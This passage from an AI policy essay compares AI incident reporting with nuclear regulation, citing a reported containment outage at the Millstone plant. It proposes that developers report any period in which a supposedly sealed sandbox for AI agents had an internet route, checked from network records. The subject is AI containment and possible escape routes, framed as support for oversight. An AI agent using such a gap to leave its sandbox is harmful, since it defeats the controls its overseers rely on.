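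One of his nuclear examples suggests a better use of the comparison. In 2024 the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported to the NRC that a secondary containment structure had been out of action for eight hours. The structure was there to hold in radiation if the reactor melted down, so its failure was reportable even though nothing suggested a meltdown was about to happen. An AI law could similarly require developers to report any period in which a supposedly sealed sandbox had a route to the internet, even if no agent had used it. Engineers could check this from network records, without estimating how many people might have died or deciding what the model intended.
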